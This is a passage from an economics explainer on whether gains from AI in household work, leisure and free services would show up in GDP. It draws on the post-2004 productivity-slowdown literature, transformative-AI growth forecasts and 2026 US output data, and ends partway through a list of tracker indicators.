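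Valuing household work differently changes the result, but not enough to affect that comparison. In the British account, unpaid services are worth 52 per cent of GDP, or 34 per cent of extended GDP. At that share, doubling their productivity would add about 3 per cent a year for ten years.

### What chatbots and robots could reach

Today's chatbots can help with only a small part of household work. Americans spend about 199 minutes a day on unpaid work, including about 10 on household paperwork and planning and 18 on shopping for goods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in personal care activities averaged 9.8 hours per day* (2026) also lists 0.19 hours, or 11 minutes, of phone calls, mail and e-mail. Together these come to 39 minutes, equal to a fifth of the time spent on unpaid work. This total overstates the time spent on digital chores, because much shopping is done in person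 and many phone calls are social.

Household robots could affect much more unpaid work. Suppose they took on all household production except care of children and adults, which makes up about 15 per cent of its value, and made the rest ten times as productive. The table shows the gain as a share of extended GDP, with the yearly rate over ten years in brackets.

| What AI improves | Share of extended GDP | Productivity | Gain if people want the same chores done | Gain if they spend the same hours and value the extra output fully |
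|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and planning | 0.8% | Doubles | 0.4% (0.04%) | 0.8% (0.08%) |
| Generous list of digital chores | 3.1% | Doubles | 1.6% (0.2%) | 3.1% (0.3%) |
| All household work | 16% | Doubles | 8% (0.8%) | 16% (1.5%) |
| Everything but care, with robots | 13.6% | Rises tenfold | 12% (1.2%) | 122% (8.3%) |

The 122 per cent in the last row is not realistic, because a family that eats one dinner a night gains little from nine more. The 12 per cent is a better guide, though it leaves out the cost of the robots. Robots would be easier to see in the statistics than chatbots, since GDP includes what households pay for them.

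### Why leisure has no ceiling

AI can save people at most the time they now spend on chores. The gains in leisure have no such limit, because AI could improve leisure without changing how long it lasts.

Leisure is also a larger base for gains than household production. Americans average 5.16 hours of leisure a day and 3.32 hours of work. If an hour of leisure is worth the hourly wage, all leisure is worth about 1.55 times labour income. Employees received 53 per cent of US national income in 2014, according to figures in Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016). Leisure would therefore be worth roughly 80 per cent of GDP, more than four times as much as household production.

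If AI made every hour of leisure 10 per cent better, the gain would be about 8 per cent of GDP. That is nearly as much as people would save if AI halved the hours and equipment needed for all household work.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, set out a model that shows where the limit disappears. It follows Gary Becker's idea that people combine purchases with their own time:

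Z = Z(C, T, Q)

Z is what someone gets out of an activity, such as playing football with their children. C is what they buy for it (the ball), T is the time they spend on it, and Q is how good the activity is for a given ball and a given hour. GDP includes only C. T can't exceed 24 hours a day, but nothing in the model limits Q. A viewer might enjoy a film that an AI system made to suit their taste twice as much as one from the television schedule, or ten times as much, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the difference.

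The wage is only a rough measure of what an hour of leisure is worth, even for leisure as it is now. Many people have no job, and the first free hour after a day's work is probably worth more than the last.

### Would anyone pay that much?

One objection to such large values is that nobody would pay them. Syverson valued all the time Americans spent on anything except work and personal care, 10.8 hours a day, at the average after-tax wage of $21.90. The result for 2015 was $86,300 a person, about twice the disposable income of $42,100, so people could not have paid that much to keep their free time.

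But income doesn't limit how much money people would want for giving something up. Someone who earns $42,100 might reasonably refuse $86,300 to go without free time for a year.

The gains from AI so far are small, measured by how much money people would accept to give it up. The average American user valued AI at about $120 a month in July 2026, or $1,440 a year, including its use at work. A 10 per cent improvement in everyone's leisure would be worth about $7,000 a person at current GDP, about five times as much.

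The objection also holds in practice, because people can't buy groceries with better leisure and governments can't tax it. Byrne and colleagues make this point about free digital services, which improve people's lives but "do not help with taxes or the budget". A forecaster who adds the value of leisure to income therefore gets a total that can't all be spent or taxed.

### The growth that went missing after 2004

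The nearest precedent for hidden AI gains is the American productivity slowdown. Output per hour grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, but only 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015. Smartphones, social networks and online video spread during the slow years, and many of the new services were free. Several economists suggested that growth had not really slowed but was going unmeasured.

Syverson calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. Without the slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion (15 per cent) higher. That is $8,400 a person, about a fifth of disposable income. Syverson raised the total to at least $3 trillion in the published version of the paper (2017).

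People already got some consumer surplus in 2004, so the free services would have to provide $8,400 per person a year on top of that. A family of four would have to value the improvements since 2004 at about $33,600 a year.

Syverson ran four tests of the idea:

- **Countries.** If free digital services hid growth, productivity should appear to slow more where more people use them. Growth slowed in 29 of 30 countries, but among the 25 with broadband figures, the size of the slowdown was unrelated to the share of homes with broadband. This is weaker than it sounds. With so few countries, the margin of error allows for a slowdown about 0.7 points a year larger in a country with 40 points more broadband.
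- **Consumer surplus.** Four estimates based on demand for broadband came to between $17 billion and $132 billion a year when Syverson updated them to 2015. A fifth, based on Goolsbee and Klenow's method of valuing the time people spend online, gave $842 billion. That is 31 per cent of the missing output.
- **Industry output.** The industries that make computers, software and digital services were only 7.7 per cent of GDP in 2004. To account for all the missing output, their real value added per worker would have had to rise by 363 per cent in 11 years.
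- **Income.** If companies paid staff to make products they gave away, national income would exceed the recorded value of output. It did exceed it after 2004, by an average of 0.4 per cent of GDP. But the gap opened in 1998, while productivity was growing fast, and it came from profits rather than pay.

Syverson calls the $842 billion estimate generous because it values everyone's free time at the average wage. In another way it is too low, because it assumes each broadband user got the same benefit in 2015 as in 2004. The whole increase therefore comes from new users and none of it from better services. The estimate could miss a lot if people got much more from the internet in 2015 than they had in 2004, but the gains would still need to be about three times Syverson's figure to fill the gap.

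### Why the errors were not new

Byrne and colleagues looked for errors in the official data and found many, but the errors had been at least as large before the slowdown.

Computers are the main example. Official price indexes understated how quickly computers of a given quality were getting cheaper, so output statistics understated how much computing equipment the country produced. Correcting this and similar errors for software and other investment adds about 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 1995 to 2004, but only 0.2 points from 2004 to 2014. The correction therefore makes the slowdown 0.3 points larger.

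The later errors mattered less because the United States was importing more of its computers. In a published comment on the paper, the economist Robert Gordon reports that imports rose from 18 per cent of computer purchases in 2002 to an average of 88 per cent in 2011–13. If a price index understates the amount of imported equipment, it understates investment and imports equally, so the errors cancel out in GDP.

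Corrections for internet quality, online shopping, fracking and global trade reduce the slowdown only a little. With all of them included, it is still slightly larger than in the official figures.

Byrne and colleagues treat free services separately because most of the value of these services comes from people's own time. They cite an estimate that free digital services added the equivalent of 0.3 points a year to business output, compared with a productivity slowdown of about 1.75 points. They argue that this 0.3 does not belong in a measure of market productivity. One of their examples is tax software, which replaced some paid preparers, as chatbots now can.

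A later review reached a similar conclusion with different estimates. Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2022), in *Why is productivity slowing down?*, estimate that measurement errors understated US growth by 0.99 points a year around 2000 and by 1.20 points around 2010. Because growth was understated in both periods, only the 0.21-point increase can help to explain the slowdown. That is 13 per cent of the 1.61-point slowdown they estimate. Most of the increase came from internet access, mobile phones and streaming. The estimates exclude consumer surplus.

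### The replies

Gordon thought that Byrne and colleagues had dismissed free services too quickly. He converted Syverson's $842 billion into 0.6 percentage points of growth a year, a third of the slowdown. To check whether that was plausible, he calculated that $842 billion comes to about $3,300 a year for each person with broadband. If each of them spent an extra hour a day online compared with 2004, that hour was worth $9, less than half the after-tax wage.

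Yet Gordon agreed the slowdown was real. Free television reached almost every American home in the early 1950s, and the same method would have given it an enormous value. Productivity growth had also slowed in 1973 and recovered in 1995. For mismeasurement to explain all three changes, the error in annual growth would have had to rise by about 1.5 points, then fall, then rise again, even though statisticians' methods barely changed.

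In the discussion of the paper, David Romer made the related point that growth depends on whether recent inventions add more surplus than earlier ones did, not on whether they add any.

Martin Baily also agreed about the slowdown but warned against concluding that statisticians measure productivity well. Official figures show little or no productivity growth in construction and services between 1987 and 2013, and they miss much of the improvement in hospital care. Errors like these could make growth look too low for decades without explaining why it slowed in 2004.

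The size of the errors is also in dispute. Goldin and colleagues cite an estimate by Leonard Nakamura that mismeasurement has grown by a point a year since the twentieth century, about five times their own figure. The two estimates cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap shows how uncertain this evidence is.

### Constant gaps, growing gaps and one-time shifts

Unmeasured output distorts a growth trend only if its share of total output changes. The table shows three ways a hypothetical economy with 100 of measured output and 20 of unmeasured output, such as home cooking, could develop over ten years.

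| What happens | Recorded growth a year | Growth including unrecorded output |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded and unrecorded output both grow by 2 per cent a year | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Recorded output grows by 2 per cent a year and unrecorded output by 8 per cent | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Both would grow by 2 per cent, but 5 per cent of recorded output moves into the home once | 1.5% | 2.0% |

If unmeasured value is a constant share of total value, GDP is too low in every year but its growth rate is right. This is why the large unmeasured value of running water doesn't make current growth figures wrong.

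If the unmeasured share is rising, recorded growth is too low for as long as the rise continues. But the rise would not create a false slowdown if the share had been rising just as fast before. In a Kent Clark Center poll of economists, Barry Eichengreen objected to the mismeasurement claim because it requires the problem to have grown, and he thought it had grown only slightly.

A one-time shift looks like a recession. In the table's third case, recorded output falls by about 3 per cent in the year of the shift, then resumes growing at 2 per cent a year from a lower level. Average growth over the ten years is therefore weaker, even though growth in the last few years looks normal. Byrne and colleagues note that such shifts are not new, citing the decline of paid servants as an example.

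Chatbots have so far replaced only a tiny amount of paid services. If each of the roughly 12 million American adults who had used AI instead of hiring someone by mid-2025 spent $300 a year less, GDP would fall by $3.6 billion, or about 0.01 per cent, before counting anything else they bought with the money. AI's consumer surplus is more likely to be widening the gap between GDP and what people gain, since it rose by as much as 0.22 per cent of GDP in the year to July 2026.

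### Does the argument carry over to AI?

The case against hidden gains is even stronger for explosive growth than it was after 2004. Suppose true growth were 30 per cent a year but measured GDP growth were 2 per cent. In a $30 trillion economy, the unmeasured 28 percentage points would be worth $8.4 trillion, or about $25,000 for every American that year. For AI to account for that gap, the average user's valuation of it would have to rise by many times its present level every year.

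Romer's point applies too, because search engines already answered many of the same questions for free.

Two of the earlier findings apply less well to AI. Syverson's largest estimate left out improvements in the service, which would be a serious omission for AI because more capable models arrive every few months. Imports also may not offset errors in AI prices as they did for computers. American companies sell AI models at home and abroad, so if statisticians miss improvements in the models, measured American GDP will be too low. That error would be in market output, separate from the unpaid gains.

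The bigger difference is in the growth figures the hidden gains are compared with. Syverson compared them with a slowdown of 1.5 points a year, but many forecasts of AI's effect on growth are much smaller. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts and models from 2023 to 2025, which range from 0.07 to 30 extra points of growth a year. Ten are at 1.5 points or below, and 13 don't discuss consumer surplus. An unmeasured gain of 0.2 points a year would be about three times the lowest forecast, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, but less than a hundredth of the highest, from a model by the research group Epoch AI.

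## Would transformative AI show up in GDP anyway?

If AI automates most paid work, GDP growth should rise so much that gains in unpaid work and leisure hardly matter to a forecast. Forecasters disagree about how long that would take once AI is capable enough, and about how high growth would go. US output data for 2026 can't settle either question yet, because they are consistent both with AI having little effect and with large effects arriving after 2027.

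### How forecasters define the event

Many forecasters define transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* collects several examples. The researcher Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, or about 30 per cent a year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses growth to judge the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to enormous ones. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years (19 per cent a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

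Cotra's definition describes how fast the economy would grow if people used the software everywhere it was profitable. AI could therefore meet the definition while recorded growth stayed at 3 per cent. A forecasting question that resolves on published GDP drops that condition, so its answer depends on adoption as well as on what AI can do.

Other definitions don't mention growth. A report on takeoff speeds from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that could readily perform about 100 per cent of cognitive tasks, whether or not anyone uses it to do them. Kokotajlo cares most about a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That could happen through a shift in political or military power, with no change in growth.

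### What economists expect from rapid progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated what AI will be able to do from what it will do to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. People first forecast US growth given everything they expected. They also read three descriptions of AI in 2030, said how likely each was, and forecast growth again as if each had come true:

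- **Slow progress.** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

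An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The descriptions covered abilities, and the researchers reminded people that regulation or habit could delay the use of those abilities.

The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 per cent in most official and private forecasts. On average, economists gave moderate progress a 47 per cent chance and rapid progress 14 per cent. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 per cent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives economists' 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress as 1 to 7 per cent. The top of that range is less than a quarter of the 30 per cent that Cotra's definition implies.

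Most of the reasons economists gave concern delay and limits. They pointed out that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that the population is ageing. Some of the people with the highest growth forecasts said GDP might stop being a relevant measure. The study is therefore evidence that economists expect slow adoption and bottlenecks, but only weak evidence that they expect AI's gains to fall outside GDP.

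In the rapid case, economists expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent by 2050. That fall would lower growth by about half a percentage point a year. GDP would reflect the lost output but not the value of the extra free time to people who wanted it.

### The case that GDP would show it

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed models of how AI could affect growth. In some, machines replace workers in production, so the supply of labor can grow as fast as the economy can build machines. These models typically predict faster growth and a smaller share of income for workers. In others, AI also does research, which improves the machines and speeds up growth further. All of this activity happens in markets, where statisticians can count it.

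*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers on such a model for the years to 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its three scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it speeds up each task and how often it replaces the worker. The scenarios are illustrations without assigned probabilities.

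| In 2030 | No AI | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital income compared with no AI | 0 | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

A rough calculation shows that most of the growth in the substantial scenario comes through investment, which GDP records well. AI affects 12 per cent of the economy's tasks and raises productivity on them by 0.45 in logarithms, or 57 per cent. Workers earn 60 per cent of income, so the direct saving is about 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.60, or 3.2 per cent of GDP, close to the model's figure of 3.1 per cent for total factor productivity. Higher returns attract investment, which leaves the economy with 13.8 per cent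 more capital. Capital earns 40 per cent of income, so this adds about 5.5 per cent. The two parts add up to 8.7 per cent, close to the model's 8.3.

Korinek and colleagues leave household production out of their model. This hardly matters in the extreme scenario, where AI adds more than 13 points to growth in 2030, because doubling the productivity of all unpaid household work over ten years would add at most 1.5 points a year to extended GDP. It matters more in the modest scenario, where AI adds only 0.4 points, because the consumer surplus from AI was already rising by as much as 0.22 per cent of GDP in the year to July 2026.

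The extreme scenario isn't an upper limit, because the model excludes advances in robotics and much of the feedback from AI research to better AI. But it assumes that by 2030 people will use AI for 60 per cent of the tasks it can do.

Robots that can do every job, including building robots, would raise growth much further. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the standard argument. Suppose a fleet of robots could double itself in a year if it did nothing else, and society spends 30 per cent of its output on building robots. The fleet and the economy then grow by 30 per cent a year, even if technology stops improving. If the robots also get better at building robots, growth speeds up. Trammell points to octopuses as a lower bound on how fast machines could copy themselves, since octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year given enough food and space.

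### Why the growth could come late

Kokotajlo argues that more capable AI could have other effects before it speeds up growth. An early system might cost $10,000 per hour of thinking, which is too expensive to replace office workers, but a group that wanted to influence a government could afford it. Governments might also keep their best systems secret instead of selling access. Kokotajlo suggests that AI might have to automate 30 per cent of people's tasks before world growth picked up, and that it could plausibly cause something irreversible by then.

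Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on its old trend. Growth did not really pick up until around 1850. The example shows that power can shift long before growth accelerates. It is weaker evidence that a single technology can shift power long before it raises growth, because ships and guns did not later raise growth the way steam engines did. Kokotajlo warns against leaning on such analogies, and says only that faster growth could come before, after or at the same time as the point of no return.

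The Gulf Times column on steam and electricity calls GDP "at best" a lagging indicator of structural change. Estimates of the lag vary. In Cunningham's summaries, Goldman Sachs economists assume that productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when about half of businesses have adopted the technology. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the delay for electricity at about 30 years.

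The two parts of the Goldman Sachs rule give different dates for AI. Twenty years from ChatGPT's release is 2042, but about 40 per cent of large American firms already reported using AI in October 2026, so the half-way mark could be close. A firm can report using AI when it uses very little, though, and electricity raised productivity only after factories had rebuilt their production lines around it. The date depends on how quickly businesses reorganise, which a yes-or-no survey question doesn't measure.

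Falling prices also hide AI's spread. Korinek and McKelvey's *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), explains that the AI sector's revenue grows much more slowly than its quality-adjusted output because the price of a given level of AI falls almost as fast as output rises. Computer chips followed the same pattern for decades, so they remained a modest share of GDP even as their output expanded enormously.

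### Why growth could stay moderate

The economists Jones and Tonetti find that automation makes growth accelerate, but very slowly, because the tasks that people still do are "weak links". If a business needs both its automated and its human tasks, the human ones limit how much it can produce.

Suppose that producing anything takes two tasks, each using half of all workers' time, and that more of one cannot make up for less of the other. If AI takes over the first task entirely, all workers move to the second and output doubles, but it rises no further however good the AI becomes. If the doubling takes 20 years, it adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth.

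The table repeats the calculation for other shares of tasks. The last column assumes businesses can, to a limited extent, make up for a shortage of one task with more of another, using the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 from Korinek and colleagues' model. Jones and Tonetti assume a lower value, so their estimates would fall between the two columns. The calculations leave out extra investment and assume people work as much as before.

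| Share of tasks that AI makes free | Rise in output if tasks can't replace each other (growth a year over 20 years) | Rise in output with limited substitution (growth a year over 20 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times (1.8%) | 2 times (3.6%) |
| 50% | 2 times (3.5%) | 4 times (7.2%) |
| 90% | 10 times (12%) | 100 times (26%) |
| 99% | 100 times (26%) | 10,000 times (58%) |

Growth reaches 30 per cent only when AI does nearly all the work. If AI did half of all work, life would be very different, but the economy might grow no faster than the median economist expects in the rapid case.

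Trammell gives another reason growth might stay moderate even after full automation. Real growth is an average of how fast the quantity of each good rises, weighted by its share of spending. When a good becomes abundant, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, so its growth counts for less.

Suppose AI doubles the quantity of some goods every year while the quantity of everything else grows by 1 per cent. If people spend 60 per cent of their money on the AI goods, the economy grows by about 60 per cent. If that share falls to 5 per cent, growth falls to about 6 per cent, and with a 1 per cent share it is only about 2 per cent, even though the AI goods are still doubling every year.

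New products can have the same effect. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 per cent a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1 per cent a year. As people fill up on food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 per cent, even though everyone is better off than if the quartets had never existed.

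Trammell thinks the omission of free services and household production can be fixed. Surveys like those behind GDP-B could fill the gap if they were accurate enough. Shifts in spending are a deeper problem because they affect any index that weights goods by their share of spending, including one that covers unpaid work.

He still takes explosive growth seriously. He gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land or human contact, will keep the growth rate from rising more than tenfold. He expects very fast growth in most of the remaining cases, but a rise of less than tenfold in a quarter of them. This leaves about an even chance that growth never reaches ten times today's rate. These are one economist's judgements, but they show how someone who expects full automation can still doubt that it will show up in GDP.

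### Could AI make GDP fall?

The research firm SemiAnalysis argues in *AI Dark Output* that AI could even reduce measured output. In its example, a company stops paying an outside provider $10,000 for a human resources service and does the work itself with $10 worth of AI. The essay concludes that GDP falls by $9,990.

That conclusion is wrong for most companies. The service is an intermediate input, like a bakery's flour, so GDP never counted it separately from what the company sells. Suppose a company with $100,000 in sales replaces a $10,000 service with a $10 AI service. Before the switch, the company's value added is $90,000 and the provider's is $10,000. Afterwards, the company's is $99,990 and the AI firm's is $10. The total is still $100,000, and the $9,990 saved has become profit.

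The argument does work when the buyer is a household, like the one in the tax example that dropped its preparer. It also works for government departments, because statisticians mostly value their services at cost. SemiAnalysis' example of a simple will is a better fit because the buyer is a household. The price of a simple will fell from $400 to $150 over 30 years, and AI can now draft one for about 50 cents.

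Price indexes make the problem worse. Statisticians usually estimate the quantity of a service by dividing spending on it by a price index. The US consumer price index for legal services has risen 4.6-fold since 1987, although simple documents have become cheaper. If spending on wills collapses and the index doesn't fall with it, the statistics will show fewer legal services even if more people have wills.

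SemiAnalysis estimates that AI could help with or take over tasks that cost about $1.5 trillion a year in wages. It says this figure does not measure missing output, and that most of its evidence so far shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them. If households directly bought a third of that work and then stopped paying for it entirely, GDP would fall by $500 billion, or 1.7 per cent of a $30 trillion economy. That one-time drop would be as large as a mild recession, but spending on other things would offset some or all of it.

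### Four scenarios

The scenarios below are rough calculations of what a forecaster would see over four years in an economy that starts at $30 trillion.

**Automated production** is Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. GDP ends up 32 per cent higher than without AI, and unemployment rises by about eight points, so hours of paid work fall by about 8 per cent. If the surplus from AI keeps growing by $67 billion a year, as in the year to July 2026, it rises by $268 billion over four years, or 0.9 per cent of GDP.

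**Abundant free services.** AI tutors, advisers and entertainers become excellent and stay free. The number of American users rises to 200 million, and the average user would want $500 a month to give AI up, compared with about $120 in July 2026. The surplus reaches $1.2 trillion a year, an increase of $1 trillion, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. GDP and paid hours stay the same.

**Paid services replaced by self-service.** Households stop buying $600 billion of services and do the work themselves with AI. At first, GDP and paid hours both fall by 2 per cent. If households keep 81 per cent of the savings after subtracting the value of their own time, as the household that dropped its tax preparer did, they gain $486 billion, or 1.6 per cent of GDP. Later, the workers who lost their jobs find new ones, and households spend the money they saved on other things.

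**High capability, low adoption.** AI is as capable as in the extreme scenario, but people use it for only 5 per cent of the tasks it can do, instead of 60 per cent. The direct saving, calculated as before, is 0.50 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 1.2 per cent. In Korinek and colleagues' results, GDP rises by roughly two and a half times the direct saving once investment responds, so here it would rise by about 3 per cent.

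| Scenario | GDP | Value that GDP misses (% of GDP) | Hours of paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated production | +32% | +0.9% | −8% |
| Abundant free services | 0 | +3.4% | 0 |
| Self-service, at first | −2% | +1.6% | −2% |
| Self-service, once workers have new jobs | 0 | +1.6% | 0 |
| Capability outruns adoption | +3% | +0.9% | About 0 |

GDP would clearly reveal transformative AI only in the automated production scenario. The early stage of self-service would look like an ordinary recession. If capability were far ahead of adoption, growth would be about 0.7 points a year higher than otherwise, which people could easily attribute to a good business cycle. Yet the AI could do half of the economy's tasks, and growth could jump once businesses caught up.

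GDP would not include the value of free services, but on these numbers that value is too small to be transformative. The average user would have to value AI at about $4,000 a month for free services to match the 32 per cent gain from automated production.

### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the disagreement is about which event matters. Someone who worries about a point of no return can accept every economic argument above and still ignore GDP, because that point could come before AI's effects show up there. Output data can't settle this difference, so a forecasting question needs to specify the event.

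The speed of adoption matters most for the next few years. The rapid case in Karger and colleagues' survey describes more capable AI than the extreme scenario does, with robots that can work in any home or factory. Yet the median economist expects growth of 3.5 per cent in the rapid case, while growth in the extreme scenario is 15.4 per cent. Much of the gap probably comes from how quickly businesses adopt AI.

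Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about the economy in 2050 came mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. If Karger and colleagues are right, better AI test scores will not bring the forecasts much closer together, and evidence about how businesses and households respond to AI will matter more.

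Over longer periods, the answer depends mainly on how much work stays with people. The weak-links table gives very different growth rates for 50, 90 and 99 per cent automation, so even a small set of remaining human tasks matters a great deal. If no human tasks remain, the answer depends on whether people spend their extra income on more of what machines already make or on new things that are still scarce.

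### What the 2026 data show

Official figures show a boom in building AI, but not yet a clear gain from using it. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, after 2.2 per cent in the second. Gross domestic income, which measures the same output by adding up what people and companies earn, grew 4.4 per cent.

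One strong quarter is poor evidence of a new trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts growth of 0.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 per cent in the second and 0.2 per cent in the fourth. Growth in each of the three quarters before the latest one was below 3.4 per cent, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The economy therefore grew by about 2.5 per cent at most over the year to the third quarter of 2026, below its average of 3.1 per cent since 1947.

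AI stands out in investment. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that, in the first estimate, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent, with information processing equipment up 37.4 per cent and software up 9.6 per cent. Econbrowser notes that businesses imported much of the equipment, so the net contribution to GDP was more modest. The biggest difference from the second quarter came from inventories, goods that companies have made but not yet sold.

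Productivity is a better test of whether AI helps businesses produce more. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a first estimate of 3.6 per cent annualised growth in output per hour. Manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.3 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published these figures before BEA revised GDP upwards, so the overall figure will probably rise too.

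Over the whole year, nonfarm business productivity rose by a smaller 2.1 per cent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). That is faster than the 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015, but slower than the 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004. AI may have contributed, but the total doesn't show how much.

Revisions can also decide forecasting questions. BEA first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 per cent, and less than a month later it raised that estimate by 0.9 points. A question on whether growth would exceed 4 per cent would have resolved as "no" in October and "yes" in November. That revision to one quarter was more than twice the 0.4 points that AI adds to yearly growth in the modest scenario.

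Korinek and colleagues' scenarios barely diverge before 2028, so the 2026 figures cannot show which is closest. Later figures could show this sooner if the effect is larger. Suppose yearly growth typically differs from a known trend by 1.5 percentage points. At the 90 per cent confidence level that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for its time-use survey, detecting an extra 0.4 points a year would take about 38 years of data, while an extra 3.4 points, as in the substantial scenario, would be detectable in a single year.

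## Which other indicators should forecasters watch?

Forecasters should read several indicators together, because each covers only part of the economy and can move for reasons unrelated to AI. The most systematic set, Stanford's Transformation Tracker, showed no decisive evidence of transformation in 2026, but it leaves out nearly all of the gains in unpaid work and leisure. Falling sales of services for tasks that households can now do themselves reveal some of those gains, but only if forecasters also know how often people still complete those tasks.

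### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The tracker grew out of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021). Nordhaus concluded that the economy was not near a singularity, a point after which computers and AI make growth keep speeding up.

His argument starts from a standard formula for growth, which here leaves out every source except machines and labour:

output growth = s × growth of capital + (1 − s) × growth of labour

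Here s is capital's share of income, and a better machine counts as more capital. If capital grows by 10 per cent a year and labour doesn't grow, output grows by 4 per cent when s is 40 per cent and by 8 per cent when s is 80 per cent. Some of that output is new machines, so faster output growth also makes capital grow faster. But s rises only if businesses can easily replace workers with machines. If they can't, workers become the bottleneck, as in the weak-links calculations, and growth slows.

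Nordhaus proposed six signs that this process had begun. Stanford's economists kept three of them.

| Nordhaus's test | Stanford's decision and reason |
|---|---|
| Businesses can easily replace labour with capital | Left out, because estimates are hard to keep up to date and interpret |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Kept |
| Capital's share of income rises | Kept |
| Capital rises relative to output | Left out, because AI could push the ratio either way |
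| Information capital, such as computers and software, becomes a larger share of all capital | Kept |
| More growth escapes the standard accounts | Left out for now, because nobody publishes regular estimates |

When Nordhaus ran the tests, only the shares of capital and of information capital pointed towards a singularity. He calculated that even if both kept rising at the same pace, a singularity would be about a century away or more.

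The sixth test matters most for gains at home, but Nordhaus's version could not have detected them. He looked for unexplained productivity growth in industries that use information technology without producing it. Such growth could reveal hidden improvements in the equipment businesses buy, but a free chatbot that plans a family's meals doesn't affect any industry's productivity.

### The twelve indicators

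Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) presents twelve US indicators for tracking a possible transformation in which machines would replace labour so well that building more of them would be enough to keep the economy growing.

| Indicator | Why transformation would raise it | Evidence on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Labour no longer limits output | Neutral |
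| Total factor productivity growth | Technology improves faster | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Output rises while hours don't | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | People who expect to be richer save less, and capital earns more | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Machines replace workers | **Strong** |
| Capital's share of the cost of electronics, through the supply chain | Machines make the parts for machines | Neutral |
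| The highest such share in any industry | As above | Neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Businesses buy more computers and chips | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Software matters more | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Ideas and code matter more than buildings | **Strong** |
| Growth in energy use | Data centres and factories need power | Neutral |
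| Growth in electricity generation | As above | Mild |

An example helps explain the two supply-chain measures. A company sells a server for $1,000. It spends $400 on parts and $300 on wages, and the other $300 goes to its owners and the upkeep of its machines. The parts supplier splits its $400 equally between wages and capital. Capital therefore receives $300 from the company's share and $200 from the supplier's, or 50 per cent of the sale price. If capital's share reached 100 per cent, machines would be making machines without any paid labour.

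The research note in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists seven indicators as neutral, three as mild and two as strong in May 2026. By July, six were neutral, four mild and two strong. In mid-November, the lab's overview page still reported no decisive evidence.

### How the economists grade each indicator

1. They convert shares to logits, ln(share ÷ (1 − share)). A share can't pass 100 per cent, but its logit can rise without limit, as a growth rate can.
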